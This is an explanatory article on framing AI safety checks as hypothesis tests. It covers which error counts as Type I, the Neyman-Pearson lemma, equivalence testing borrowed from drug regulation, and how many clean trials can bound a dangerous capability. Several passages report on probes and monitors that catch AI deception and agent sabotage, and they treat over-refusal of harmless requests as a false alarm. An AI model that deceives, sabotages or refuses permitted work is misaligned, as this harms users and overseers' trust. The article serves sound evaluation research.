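# Which mistake counts as Type I when AI safety checks are framed as hypothesis tests

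## Null hypotheses, Type I errors and Type II errors

A statistical hypothesis test uses data to choose between two claims. The null hypothesis stands unless the data are strong enough to reject it, in which case the alternative hypothesis replaces it. Researchers who check AI systems for danger run tests of this kind, often without calling them hypothesis tests. They ask whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, or whether something a model has written is a lie. Someone must first choose which claim is the null hypothesis. That choice determines which of two possible mistakes the test limits to a fixed maximum probability, and which claim stands when the data are inconclusive.

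Suppose a developer runs a new model 250 times on a dangerous task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and the model fails every time. Two evaluators examine the results. Both count the model as capable if its true success rate is at least 1 percent, and both want at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting their null hypothesis.

The first evaluator's null hypothesis is that the model is incapable. The 250 failures are no evidence against that, so the evaluator keeps the null hypothesis and reports that the model lacks the dangerous capability. The second evaluator's null hypothesis is that the model is capable. A model that succeeds in exactly 1 percent of attempts would fail 250 times in a row with probability 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. That is above the 5 percent limit, so this evaluator cannot reject the null hypothesis and reports that the model must still count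 as capable.

Both evaluators calculated correctly. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls the 8 percent the probability of "false certification" and calculates that 299 clean trials would bring it below 5 percent. The two evaluators would therefore have agreed after 49 more clean trials. These figures assume independent runs. As Kaur points out, real test suites often contain many variations on a few templates, which makes it easier for a dangerous model to pass every trial.

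### The parts of a test

A Type I error is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and a Type II error is failing to reject it when it is false. The first evaluator would make a Type I error by calling an incapable model capable, and the second by calling a capable model incapable.

The significance level, alpha, is the highest Type I error rate the tester will accept, set in advance. Here it is 5 percent, which Li and Tong (2020), in *Statistical hypothesis testing versus machine-learning binary classification*, describe as an arbitrary textbook convention. Alpha is a rate among cases in which the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that a given rejection is mistaken, which also depends on the base rate, the share of items that are unsafe.

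Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. The tester has to state the alternative because power depends on it. With 250 runs and an alpha of 5 percent, the first evaluator can call the model capable only after six or more successes. A model at the 1 percent danger line produces that many about 4 percent of the time, but it produces five or more about 11 percent of the time, which exceeds alpha. If the model's true success rate is 5 percent, the test has a power of 99 percent. If the true rate is 2 percent, twice the danger line, the power is only 38 percent.

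The second evaluator is worse off. Zero successes is the lowest possible count and zero was not enough, so with 250 runs that test has no power at all, even if the model could never do the task. Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who developed the theory of testing with Egon Pearson, discussed a milder case. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, describes an experiment with an alpha of 0.01 and a power of 0.02, and judges it "not worth performing". (Neyman writes β for power. Many other authors write β for the Type II error rate, which is one minus the power.)

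Most checks reduce the data to a single number, called a score, and compare it with a threshold. The first evaluator's score is the number of successes, and the threshold is six. A refusal classifier computes a score for each request to a model and blocks the requests it classifies as harmful. A deception detector computes a score for each statement a model makes. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, write the rule as "flag item x if f(x) > c", where f computes the score and c is the threshold. They also show that tuning c on the available data does not guarantee a true Type I error rate within the chosen alpha. In each of 1,000 simulated data sets, they picked the lowest threshold whose observed Type I error rate was at most 5 percent, but only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true rate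 that low.

Strictly speaking, a classifier is not a hypothesis test. In Li and Tong's account, a test uses a whole sample, such as the 250 runs, to draw one conclusion about a population, and it always has a default answer. A classifier learns from labelled examples and classifies each item, and both kinds of mistake may count as equally bad. Testing terms fit refusal classifiers and deception detectors once someone sets a fixed limit on the rate of one mistake and then makes the other as rare as possible. Tong and colleagues call this Neyman-Pearson classification.

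### False positives and Type I errors

Papers on classifiers and detectors usually use the term "false positive". A "positive" is whatever the detector is built to find, such as a harmful request, a dangerous skill or a lie. A false positive is a positive verdict on an item that lacks the property, whichever null hypothesis the tester picks, but which mistake counts as the Type I error depends on that choice. The two terms refer to the same mistake only if the null hypothesis is that the item is safe.

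*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses "Type I error" and "false positive" for different mistakes. It aims to certify that a language model's failure rate is below some tolerance, using a second language model to judge the answers. The null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at or above the tolerance, so a Type I error is certifying an unreliable model. The judge's false positive rate is the probability that it flags a sound answer as a failure. The test has to account for both errors. Suppose the judge flags 90 percent of bad answers and 10 percent of good ones, and the tolerance is 5 percent. A model exactly at the tolerance will then have an apparent failure rate of 0.10 + (0.90 − 0.10) × 0.05, or 14 percent, so the test must compare the judge's reported failure rate with 14 percent instead of 5.

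Medical examples cause the same trouble. Tong and colleagues first equate the Type I error rate with the false positive rate, but their example of a Type I error is misdiagnosing a cancer patient as healthy, which a doctor would call a false negative. Their usage is valid because they reserve "type I" for the error that takes priority and treat the class labels as interchangeable. In 2020, two of the same three authors, Li and Tong, described limiting this error as controlling the false negative rate.

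The terms "false alarm" and "miss" avoid the confusion because their meanings don't depend on the null hypothesis. A false alarm is judging an item unsafe, deceptive or capable when it is not, and a miss is judging it safe, honest or incapable when it is not. The false alarm is the Type I error under a safe null, which is the null hypothesis that the item is safe, honest or incapable. The miss is the Type I error under an unsafe null, which is the null hypothesis that the item is unsafe, deceptive or capable.

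| Check | Type I error under a safe null | Who bears it | Type I error under an unsafe null | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal classifier | Blocking a harmless request | The user who had a legitimate purpose | Letting a harmful request through | People whom the user goes on to harm |
| Capability evaluation | Calling an incapable model capable | The developer, who delays or restricts the release, and waiting customers | Calling a capable model incapable | The public, through misuse or accidents |
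| Deception detector | Flagging an honest statement as a lie | The operator, who investigates for nothing | Accepting a lie as honest | Whoever relies on the statement |

The first row matches how *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guardrail models (another name for refusal classifiers), presents its results. *TRACE* compares 18 guardrails on both mistakes, failing to block unsafe content and refusing safe content, and finds that the balance between the two varies widely across guardrails.

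False alarms mainly harm the developer and its customers, while misses largely harm outsiders. This division is least clear for deception detectors, since the person deceived may well be the customer. Who chooses the null hypothesis still matters, because a developer who chooses safety as the null puts the fixed limit on false alarms, the mistake that hurts the developer most.

### Neyman's rule

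Neyman later said that the theory he and Pearson published in 1933 rests on the observation that a test can go wrong in two ways, and that one error may matter more in practice than the other. Under his rule, a good test keeps the probability of the more important error acceptably low, and then makes the less important error as improbable as possible.

In 1977 Neyman used this ranking to set a naming convention, which he presented as a slight modification of the original theory. The tester first decides which error is more important to avoid and calls it the "error of the first kind". The "hypothesis tested", which most authors now call the null hypothesis, is then the claim whose wrongful rejection would be that error.

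Neyman gives the example of a chemical that a company wants to sell as a food additive or cosmetic. An experimenter exposes some mice to it, keeps others as controls, and counts the cancer deaths in each group. The experimenter may wrongly conclude that the chemical causes cancer, or wrongly conclude that it does not. The manufacturer may well care more about avoiding the first mistake, so its null hypothesis is that the chemical is not carcinogenic. A prospective user fears the second mistake more, so the user's null hypothesis is "unambiguously" that the chemical is carcinogenic, and the user will want a very small alpha. In the case of the 250 failed runs, the first evaluator chose the null hypothesis as the manufacturer would, and the second chose it as the user would.

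No calculation settles which of them is right. Neyman says the ranking depends on circumstances and on the researcher's subjective attitudes, though the consequences of each error are an obvious place to look for reasons. The ranking can also vary among people on the same side. The psychologist Karl Wuensch gave statistics students a similar case, about a blood-pressure drug that might cause tumours. In *Evaluating the relative seriousness of type I versus type II errors* (1994), he remarks that a patient whom no existing drug helps may fear a false alarm more than a miss, and so may a shareholder in the drug company.

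The number of people affected by each error can also matter. In the email discussion that accompanies Wuensch's paper, Michael Smithson imagines testing all 17 million Australians for HIV, with an error rate of 1 percent in each direction. If 50,000 people carry the virus, 500 of them will test negative and 169,500 uninfected people will test positive. Smithson asks students which error is more serious and warns them that the answer may change with the circumstances.

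### The "no effect" convention

Many textbooks teach a different rule, that the null hypothesis is the claim of no effect, or more formally the claim that contains an equals sign. Wuensch applies this rule to the blood-pressure drug. Untreated rats of the strain develop tumours 10 percent of the time, so the null hypothesis is that treated rats develop them at a rate of 10 percent or less, meaning that the drug is safe. Declaring an unsafe drug safe is then a Type II error. Most of Wuensch's students thought this was worse than the Type I error, but alpha does not limit how often it happens. When the question is whether the drug lowers blood pressure, the null hypothesis under the textbook rule is that it does not. Here most students thought the Type I error, approving a useless drug, was worse, so the textbook rule agrees with Neyman's.

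Wuensch keeps the null hypothesis as it is in the tumour case and instead suggests accepting a higher alpha, or gaining power through larger samples and less noisy measurements. This can work, but only if the experimenter notices the problem. Wuensch observes that, without such adjustments, the small samples and 5 percent alpha customary in psychology make a Type II error much more likely than a Type I error.

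The convention has a practical basis. To compute a Type I error rate, a tester needs to know how the data would look if the null hypothesis were true. "The tumour rate is 10 percent" specifies this, but "the drug causes tumours" doesn't, because it covers every rate above 10 percent, including rates too close to 10 percent for any experiment to detect the difference. A tester can fix this by setting a threshold, for instance by taking as the null hypothesis that the drug raises the rate to 12 percent or more. That hypothesis also contains an equals sign, as does the unsafe null of Feng and colleagues, that the failure rate is greater than or equal to the tolerance. The convention favours the safe null because testers habitually start from "no effect", not because the null contains an equals sign.

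A capability study shows how this habit can be risky. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work through laboratory tasks that model the making of a virus, using either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without. The null hypothesis was that the models do not help, and the test did not reject it (P = 0.759).

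So few people finished, however, that the trial had only about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. If the models did double those odds, a trial like this one would miss the effect about two times in three. That miss is the Type II error here, and in biosecurity it is the outcome to fear. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the low power and do not treat the result as proof of no effect. In a separate Bayesian analysis, they estimate that the models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

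Research on detectors for AI systems generally follows the same convention without stating it. You can tell from which error rate a paper fixes first. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) builds probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to catch statements the model believes to be false. To compare detectors of sabotage by AI agents, it sets each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores for innocent steps, so that 1 percent of those steps raise a false alarm, and then reports what share of the sabotage each detector catches. This is a test with an alpha of 1 percent, where the null hypothesis is that a step is safe. However, the thresholds were chosen on the same steps that were scored, so the 1 percent rate may not hold for new ones.

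*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, also fixes the false-alarm rate first. At a 2 percent false-alarm rate on neutral turns, its probe for falsification catches 56.8 percent of the runs that contain it. Lowering the rate to 1 percent reduces the share caught to 18.9 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) likewise puts the fixed limit on false alarms, listing "stringent false positive" constraints among the conditions for deploying refusal classifiers.

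Work on certifying whole models is less uniform. Feng and colleagues explicitly state that their null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe. Kaur uses H₀, the usual symbol for a null hypothesis, to mean that the risk is acceptable, but then requires enough trials to keep the probability of false certification below 5 percent. That requirement limits misses, in which a dangerous model is certified, so by Neyman's rule the hypothesis tested is that the model is dangerous, despite the notation.

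## How swapping the null hypothesis changes the verdict

The two evaluators who examined the same 250 failed runs reached opposite verdicts because they started from opposite null hypotheses. In the simplest case, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem from 1933, implies that the same family of tests is best for both evaluators and that swapping the null hypothesis only moves the threshold.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

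The lemma applies when each of the two hypotheses specifies the probability of every possible result. Neyman calls such a hypothesis "simple". For the blood-pressure drug, "the tumour rate is 10 percent" is simple and "the drug causes tumours" is not.

Suppose an item is either safe or unsafe, and both hypotheses are simple. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the item is unsafe divided by its probability if the item is safe. For a continuous score, probability densities replace probabilities. A ratio of 10 means the result is ten times as probable from an unsafe item as from a safe one.

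A tester with a safe null fixes alpha and then wants as much power as possible. Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), proved that the most powerful test for a given alpha rejects the null hypothesis when the likelihood ratio is at least some constant k, with k set so that the Type I error rate equals alpha.

The proof takes a few lines. Compare the likelihood-ratio test with any rival that has the same alpha, and ignore the results on which both tests reject the null. Let A be the results on which only the likelihood-ratio test rejects it, and B the results on which only the rival does. Because the two tests have the same alpha, A and B are equally probable if the item is safe. Every result in A has a likelihood ratio of at least k, and every result in B has a ratio below k. Therefore:

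P(A if unsafe) ≥ k × P(A if safe) = k × P(B if safe) ≥ P(B if unsafe)

The likelihood-ratio test catches at least as many unsafe items as the rival does, for the same rate of false alarms.

Neyman and Pearson give an example of how much more often a tester misses a real effect by not using the best test. Someone takes five measurements from a normal population with a known mean and tests, at an alpha of 1 percent, whether the standard deviation is larger than claimed. If it is really twice the claimed value, the best test fails to detect this 42 percent of the time. A test that uses the ordinary sample variance, which ignores the known mean, fails 49 percent of the time. If the standard deviation is three times the claimed value, the failure rates are 11 and 17 percent.

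### Two thresholds on one curve

The proof also works with "safe" and "unsafe" exchanged. A tester whose null hypothesis is that the item is unsafe should reject it, and clear the item, when the likelihood ratio is low enough. Both testers therefore rank items in the same order, by likelihood ratio, and differ only in the threshold they set.

In a simple example, a detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for safe items and 2 for unsafe items. The likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe at a score of x is exp(2x − 2). This ratio increases with x, so a threshold on the score is also a threshold on the likelihood ratio. At a score of 1, halfway between the two means, the ratio is 1.

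If the null hypothesis is that an item is safe and alpha is 1 percent, the tester flags scores above 2.33, because only 1 percent of safe items score that high. The tester then misses the 63 percent or so of unsafe items that score below 2.33. If the null hypothesis is that an item is unsafe and alpha is the same, the tester clears only scores below −0.33, because only 1 percent of unsafe items score that low. About 63 percent of safe items score higher and become false alarms.

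| Threshold | Likelihood ratio there | False alarms | Misses | Test with this threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 14.2 | 1% | 63% | Safe null, alpha 1% |
| 1.64 | 3.6 | 5% | 36% | Safe null, alpha 5% |
| 1.00 | 1 | 16% | 16% | Either null, alpha 16% |
| 0.36 | 0.28 | 36% | 5% | Unsafe null, alpha 5% |
| −0.33 | 0.07 | 63% | 1% | Unsafe null, alpha 1% |

All five rows lie on a single curve of misses against false alarms, and no test based on this score can do better than the curve. A tester with a safe null could even reach the bottom row by accepting an alpha of 63 percent. In practice testers keep alpha at 1 or 5 percent out of habit, and this habit gives the choice of null its force. Under the safe null, a score must be 14 times as probable from an unsafe item before the tester flags it. Under the unsafe null, a score must be 14 times as probable from a safe item before the tester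 clears it. (Together with a base rate, each threshold also implies a ratio between the costs of the two errors.)

The example depends on the likelihood ratio rising with the score, which may not be true of real detectors. If the unsafe scores had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, a score of −3 would be about twice as probable from an unsafe item as from a safe one. A tester who cleared every low score would then clear some of the more suspicious items. The lemma still holds, but the tester has to rank items by likelihood ratio instead of raw score.

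### Scores that reject neither null hypothesis

Scores between −0.33 and 2.33 reject neither null hypothesis at an alpha of 1 percent. Suppose the detector scores 1,000 safe items and 1,000 unsafe ones. About 372 unsafe items and 10 safe ones will score above 2.33, and both testers will flag them. About 372 safe items and 10 unsafe ones will score below −0.33, and both testers will clear them. The testers will disagree about all the remaining 1,236 items, 618 of each kind, which score in between.

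In this middle zone, the verdict depends on the tester's default. An item that scores 2 passes under the safe null even though 2 is the average score of unsafe items, and an item that scores 0 stays flagged under the unsafe null even though 0 is the average score of safe items.

In Neyman and Pearson's account, a tester rejects the hypothesis for some results and, for all others, may accept it or "remain in doubt". An AI developer could send items that remain in doubt to a human reviewer or test them further. In the meantime, the developer still has to decide whether a chatbot answers a request, or whether to sell access to a new model.

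Further tests shrink the zone. If the detector could score each item six times, with independent errors, the average of the six scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.41. A single threshold at 1 would then keep both error rates at about 0.7 percent, so both testers could meet their 1 percent limit whichever null hypothesis they had chosen. Five scores would fall just short, with both error rates at about 1.3 percent. But the errors may not be independent, since a detector that scores an item wrongly once may well make the same error every time.

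### Hypotheses that cover a range of values

Few real hypotheses are simple. "Unsafe" usually means at least as dangerous as some limit, which covers many degrees of danger. To adapt the example, suppose each item has a true hazard level, and its score is that level plus random error with a standard deviation of 1. An item is safe if its level is 0 or lower and unsafe if its level is 2 or higher.

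The Type I error rate must now stay at or below alpha for every hazard level in the null hypothesis, so the threshold is based on the worst case. For the unsafe null, the worst case is a level of exactly 2, because a more dangerous item is less likely to get a low score. An item at level 3, for example, would score below −0.33 only about 0.04 percent of the time. For the safe null, the worst case is a level of exactly 0. The thresholds therefore stay at −0.33 and 2.33.

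This definition leaves a gap, since an item at level 1 is neither safe nor unsafe. If the tester closes the gap by drawing one line at level 1, the worst case under both null hypotheses becomes an item on that line. A tester with the safe null can then flag only items that score above 3.33, and a tester with the unsafe null can clear only items that score below −1.33. An item at level 0 now has only a 9 percent chance of being cleared. An item barely on the safe side of the line has about a 1 percent chance, roughly the same as an item barely on the unsafe side, because the two tend to get almost the same scores. A tester who uses the unsafe null therefore has to say how far below the line an item must be to have a good chance of passing.

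The lemma also guarantees less here. Neyman and Pearson found that, for a normal mean like the one in this example, a single threshold is best against every alternative on one side of the null hypothesis. When alternatives lie on both sides, no single test is best against all of them.

A range of values also makes it easier to misread a failure to reject the null hypothesis. If a tester whose null hypothesis is safety does not flag an item that scores 2, the item's hazard level may be 0, but it could as easily be 2 or 3. The result is compatible with the null hypothesis but is not evidence for it. A tester who wants evidence of safety has to make danger the null hypothesis and reject it.

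### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests in medicine

Drug regulators have required this reversal for decades. The manufacturer of a generic drug must show that its product delivers about as much of the active ingredient into the blood as the original. If the null hypothesis is "no difference", a small and careless study helps the manufacturer, because it is unlikely to detect a difference even if one exists.

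Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, describes the industry's first attempt to fix this. Under the "power approach", analysts tested the hypothesis of no difference at an alpha of 5 percent. They declared the products equivalent if they could not reject that hypothesis and the study had an estimated power of at least 80 percent to detect a difference large enough to matter. Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), compares this with two one-sided tests, where the null hypothesis is that the products differ by at least a set margin. To declare equivalence, the analyst must reject both the claim that the new product delivers too little and the claim that it delivers too much.

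The two methods can give opposite verdicts on the same data. Suppose the margin is 20 units and a small study finds a difference of 10. If the standard error of that difference is 6, the products count as equivalent under the power approach but not under the two one-sided tests, because the true difference could plausibly exceed 20. If the standard error is 2, the estimate is precise enough to place the difference well within the margin, so the products pass the two one-sided tests. They now fail the power approach, because the difference is statistically significant. Under the power approach, a more precise study with the same estimate can therefore make equivalence harder to show, which Schuirmann calls "an illogical property". Many users also believed that the power approach limited wrong declarations of equivalence to 5 percent. Schuirmann calculates that the rate can reach 6 percent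 in a small study and 9.6 percent in a larger one, and that it approaches 20 percent as studies grow.

The FDA has recommended two one-sided tests since 1992. In the FDA's draft *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), the Type I error is concluding that two products are equivalent when they are not. The FDA (2026) made the draft final under the same title in May 2026. Usually, a 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' averages must lie between 80 and 125 percent. Schuirmann leaves the choice of margin, which is not a statistical matter, to experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics.

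A non-inferiority trial reverses the null hypothesis in one direction only. Researchers use it when an effective treatment exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. Under the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse than the existing one by a margin M or more. The trial succeeds if the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the new drug's shortfall is below M.

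Two of the FDA's illustrations show how this differs from a test of "no difference". In one, the observed average difference between the drugs is zero, but the interval is so wide that it extends past M, so the new drug fails. In the other, the whole interval lies between zero and M, so the new drug passes even though the trial shows that it is worse than the old one. A test of "no difference" would have found no significant difference in the first trial and would have found the new drug inferior in the second.

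The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) applies the same reasoning to side effects. It includes trials of "non-inferior safety", which aim to show that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. The null hypothesis is that the treatment does raise the risk by that much, which corresponds to the unsafe null for AI systems.

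Reversing the null hypothesis creates a new risk, because an insensitive test can then produce a false pass. The EMA warns that a trial may lack "assay sensitivity", the ability to detect a difference that exists. For instance, both groups may fare alike because patients do not take their medicine. This does not make a false claim of superiority more likely in an ordinary trial, but it makes a false pass more likely in a non-inferiority or equivalence trial, because the treatments look more similar than they are. A null hypothesis that the system is unsafe therefore protects against false passes caused by small samples, but not against those caused by an insensitive test. Capability evaluations of AI models have the same problem if elicitation is poor, because a model that could do a task with better tools will fail it however many times the evaluators repeat the test.

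Some AI researchers have adopted equivalence tests. *Speculative decoding* speeds up a language model by having a smaller model draft text for it to check. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) tests whether this makes the answers less safe. For one version of the technique, tests of "no difference" found no significant change in any of three pairs of models. However, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect in a single pair was between 7.4 and 8.3 percentage points, so these results alone could not exclude a loss of five points. The study also ran equivalence tests with a margin of 3 points, and 25 of 27 comparisons passed. The two that failed concerned general capability, not safety, and the observed difference in both was zero. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* attributes these failures to the interval formula, which is unreliable near a perfect score.

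Very large samples create the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what language models can report about their own computation, has more than 11,000 paired trials, enough that even a trivial effect would lead it to reject "no effect". It therefore tests for equivalence to chance, and reports the smallest margin that the data support instead of fixing one. If a score of 0.5 means guessing, an estimate of 0.51 with a standard error of 0.005 would show, at an alpha of 5 percent, that performance is within about 0.018 of chance. Readers can judge whether an effect of that size would matter.

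### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of uses. Reporting an interval might seem to remove the need to choose a null hypothesis. In the 1980s some epidemiologists wanted to replace hypothesis tests in their literature with confidence intervals, as the philosopher Deborah Mayo recounts in *Toward a More Objective Understanding of the Evidence of Carcinogenic Risk* (1988).

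A confidence interval gives the results of both tests. In the example with hazard levels, the score plus or minus 2.33 is a 98 percent confidence interval for an item's level, with a 1 percent chance of error at each end. If the upper end is below 2, which happens when the score is below −0.33, the tester can reject the unsafe null. If the lower end is above 0, which happens when the score is above 2.33, the tester can reject the safe null. For an item that scores 1, the interval runs from −1.33 to 3.33, which includes both safe and unsafe levels.

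The interval is more informative than "not rejected", and a developer and a regulator can both read it with their own concerns in mind. To act on it, they still need a rule for which end of the interval to check, and choosing that end amounts to choosing the null hypothesis. Allowing the item unless the lower end is above 0 is the test with the safe null, and blocking it unless the upper end is below 2 is the test with the unsafe null.

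*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, makes this choice explicitly by treating safety as "an upper bound, not a zero count". In a control condition, where any signal would be false, its evaluator raised no signal on any of 20 components. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the false-signal rate was 13.9 percent, below the 20 percent tolerance set in advance, so the result counted as safe. With a 10 percent tolerance, the same result would have failed. Counting the same data in finer units gives 0 out of 54 and an upper bound of 5.4 percent, which would pass either tolerance, so the rule must also specify what counts as one observation.

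The European Medicines Agency notes that rejecting the null hypothesis in a drug trial does not automatically lead to approval, because the agency also weighs the drug's benefits and risks and the quality of the trial.

### What a non-rejection can show

Mayo objects to the automatic use of tests, where results are reported only as "accept" or "reject" and readers take each acceptance as a finding of no risk. Her case study is formaldehyde. Early in 1981, staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommended priority review of the chemical, mainly because it had caused cancer in rats. By September, after a change of administration, the agency had reversed the recommendation using the same data, now giving more weight to studies of exposed workers that had found no statistically significant increase in cancer.

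One of these studies covered workers at the chemical company Du Pont, which concluded that those exposed to formaldehyde had cancer rates no higher than others. The null hypothesis was that formaldehyde does not raise the risk of cancer. If exposure had doubled the risk of cancer of the larynx or pharynx, the study would have had a 4 percent chance of rejecting that hypothesis. For lung cancer the chance was 37 percent, about the same as in the 2026 trial of novices in the biology laboratory. Mayo compares this to a fire alarm that would probably not go off even in a bad fire, so its silence is no reason to think that there is no fire.

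Mayo proposes treating a failure to reject as evidence that the risk is below a certain level only to the extent that a risk of that level would probably have produced a larger observed difference. The Du Pont study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2.9-fold increase in lung cancer, a 42.5-fold increase in cancer of the larynx and a 57.5-fold increase in cancer of the pharynx. At most, its results are evidence against increases of about those sizes.

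The rule separates results that get the same verdict under the safe null. Scores of 0, 1 and 2.2 all fall below 2.33, so a tester with a safe null and an alpha of 1 percent flags none of them. An item at hazard level 2 would score above 0 about 98 percent of the time, above 1 about 84 percent of the time, and above 2.2 only 42 percent of the time. A score of 0 is therefore good evidence that the item's level is below 2, a score of 1 is weaker evidence, and a score of 2.2 is hardly evidence at all. Mayo suggests 90 or 95 percent as a benchmark. At 95 percent, only scores below 0.36 count as good evidence that an item is not unsafe, and 0.36 is also the threshold for an unsafe null with an alpha of 5 percent. A reader can thus test the unsafe null even if the tester chose the safe one, provided the tester reports the score and not just the verdict.

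Mayo also opposes raising alpha to compensate for low power, a common remedy that Wuensch recommends for the blood-pressure drug. If the tester flags every score above 0.4, about 34 percent of safe items will exceed the threshold, so a score just above it is poor evidence of danger. This point about evidence is correct, but the lower threshold could still be a good rule for action, because blocking a weakly suspicious request may be sensible if a miss would be disastrous. Neyman and Pearson described tests in terms of action, as rules to "govern our behaviour" that keep errors rare in the long run, and not as ways of learning whether a particular hypothesis is true.

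Mayo accepts that deciding how much risk is too much is a matter of policy. But she argues that once someone has named a level, whether the data rule it out is an empirical question that people with different policies can settle together. In the formaldehyde case, the law set the rule for action, requiring only that there "may be a reasonable basis" to conclude that the chemical posed a significant risk. Studies too weak to rule out a doubling of some cancers could not show that there was no such basis. The EPA gave formaldehyde priority status in 1985, after its scientific reasoning was criticized.

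## Testing whether a dangerous capability is absent

Mayo's approach requires someone to name a level of risk before asking whether the data rule it out. In a capability evaluation, that level is the danger threshold p₀, the lowest success rate on a dangerous task at which the evaluator counts the model as capable. The capability rate p is the probability that the model succeeds in a single attempt at the task. The evaluator runs n independent trials and counts k successes. The unsafe null is that p is at least p₀, and the safe null is that p is below p₀.

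The right p₀ depends on how many attempts a user could make. A model that succeeds on 1 percent of attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts. A p₀ of 1 percent is therefore too lenient if an attacker can easily make hundreds of attempts and recognise the one that worked.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided test, in which the evaluator has to show that p is below p₀. According to the paper, current evaluations readily show what a model can do but rarely provide rigorous evidence that it cannot do something at a rate that matters for policy.

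### The exact binomial test

If the trials are independent, the probability of exactly k successes is

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials succeed. As with the single line between hazard levels, the worst case under both null hypotheses is a model exactly at p₀. Under the unsafe null, the evaluator calculates the probability of k or fewer successes at p₀, and clears the model if this is at most alpha. Under the safe null, the evaluator calculates the probability of k or more successes at p₀, and flags the model if that is at most alpha.

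With 100 trials, a threshold of 1 percent and an alpha of 5 percent, the results are as follows.

| Successes in 100 trials | Probability of this many or fewer at p₀ | Probability of this many or more at p₀ | Verdict under the unsafe null | Verdict under the safe null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 100% | Not cleared | Not flagged |
| 1 | 74% | 63% | Not cleared | Not flagged |
| 2 | 92% | 26% | Not cleared | Not flagged |
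| 3 | 98% | 8% | Not cleared | Not flagged |
| 4 | 99.7% | 2% | Not cleared | Flagged |

As with the 250 failed runs, no result can clear the model under the unsafe null. Under the safe null, the model passes by default with up to three successes in 100 runs. Three successes would put the observed rate at three times the threshold and the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate at 7.6 percent.

### How many clean trials are enough

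A model at the threshold gets through n trials without a success with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. To keep this at or below alpha, the evaluator needs

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p₀)

With an alpha of 5 percent, this gives 299 trials for a threshold of 1 percent and 2,995 for a threshold of 0.1 percent. For small thresholds, the number of trials is close to 3/p₀, so a threshold ten times lower requires about ten times as many.

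Solving the same equation for the rate gives an upper bound of 1 − α^(1/n) after n clean trials, or roughly 3/n at 95 percent confidence. After 100 clean trials, the bound on the capability rate is 2.95 percent. Kaur gives bounds of 0.57 percent for 520 clean trials and 0.14 percent for 2,100, and recommends that developers publish these bounds, since they already have the numbers. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* uses the same formula for its 13.9 percent bound and offers no guarantee for untested kinds of component.

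If a test produces no harmful outputs, the lower bound on their probability is zero, however many trials were run. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), ordinary sampling typically gives this result for models trained to avoid harm, because harmful outputs are so rare. An evaluator whose null hypothesis is that the model is safe then has no grounds for rejecting that hypothesis. The paper's method steers the model's text towards harmful outputs, which yields a higher lower bound that is still mathematically valid.

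A plan that allows no successes uses the fewest trials but often fails to clear safe models. An evaluator can clear them more often by allowing a few successes, but the test then needs more trials. All three plans below use a threshold of 1 percent and an alpha of 5 percent.

| Trials | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 0.5% |
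|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 39% |

A model whose success rate is half the threshold is hard to clear under any of these plans. To have an 80 percent chance of clearing it, the evaluator would need about 1,900 trials, with up to 12 successes allowed. A developer who expects a model to be only slightly below the danger threshold should plan a much larger test than the 299-trial minimum.

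A test can allow some successes because a success is not always evidence of danger. Kaur compares a rate of 1 percent with a rate of 0.5 percent. A single harmful output in 520 trials is about seven times as probable at the lower rate, because a model at 1 percent would produce about five on average.

### The size of existing test suites

The same arithmetic applies when a "success" is a harmful answer to a prompt. Kaur examines eight widely used test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough to keep the probability of false certification below 5 percent for a harm rate of 1 percent, but none is large enough for a rate of 0.1 percent. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts would have a 73 percent chance of passing StrongREJECT (313 prompts), a 59 percent chance of passing AdvBench (520 prompts), and a 12 percent chance of passing a suite of 2,100 prompts,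 the size of the largest.

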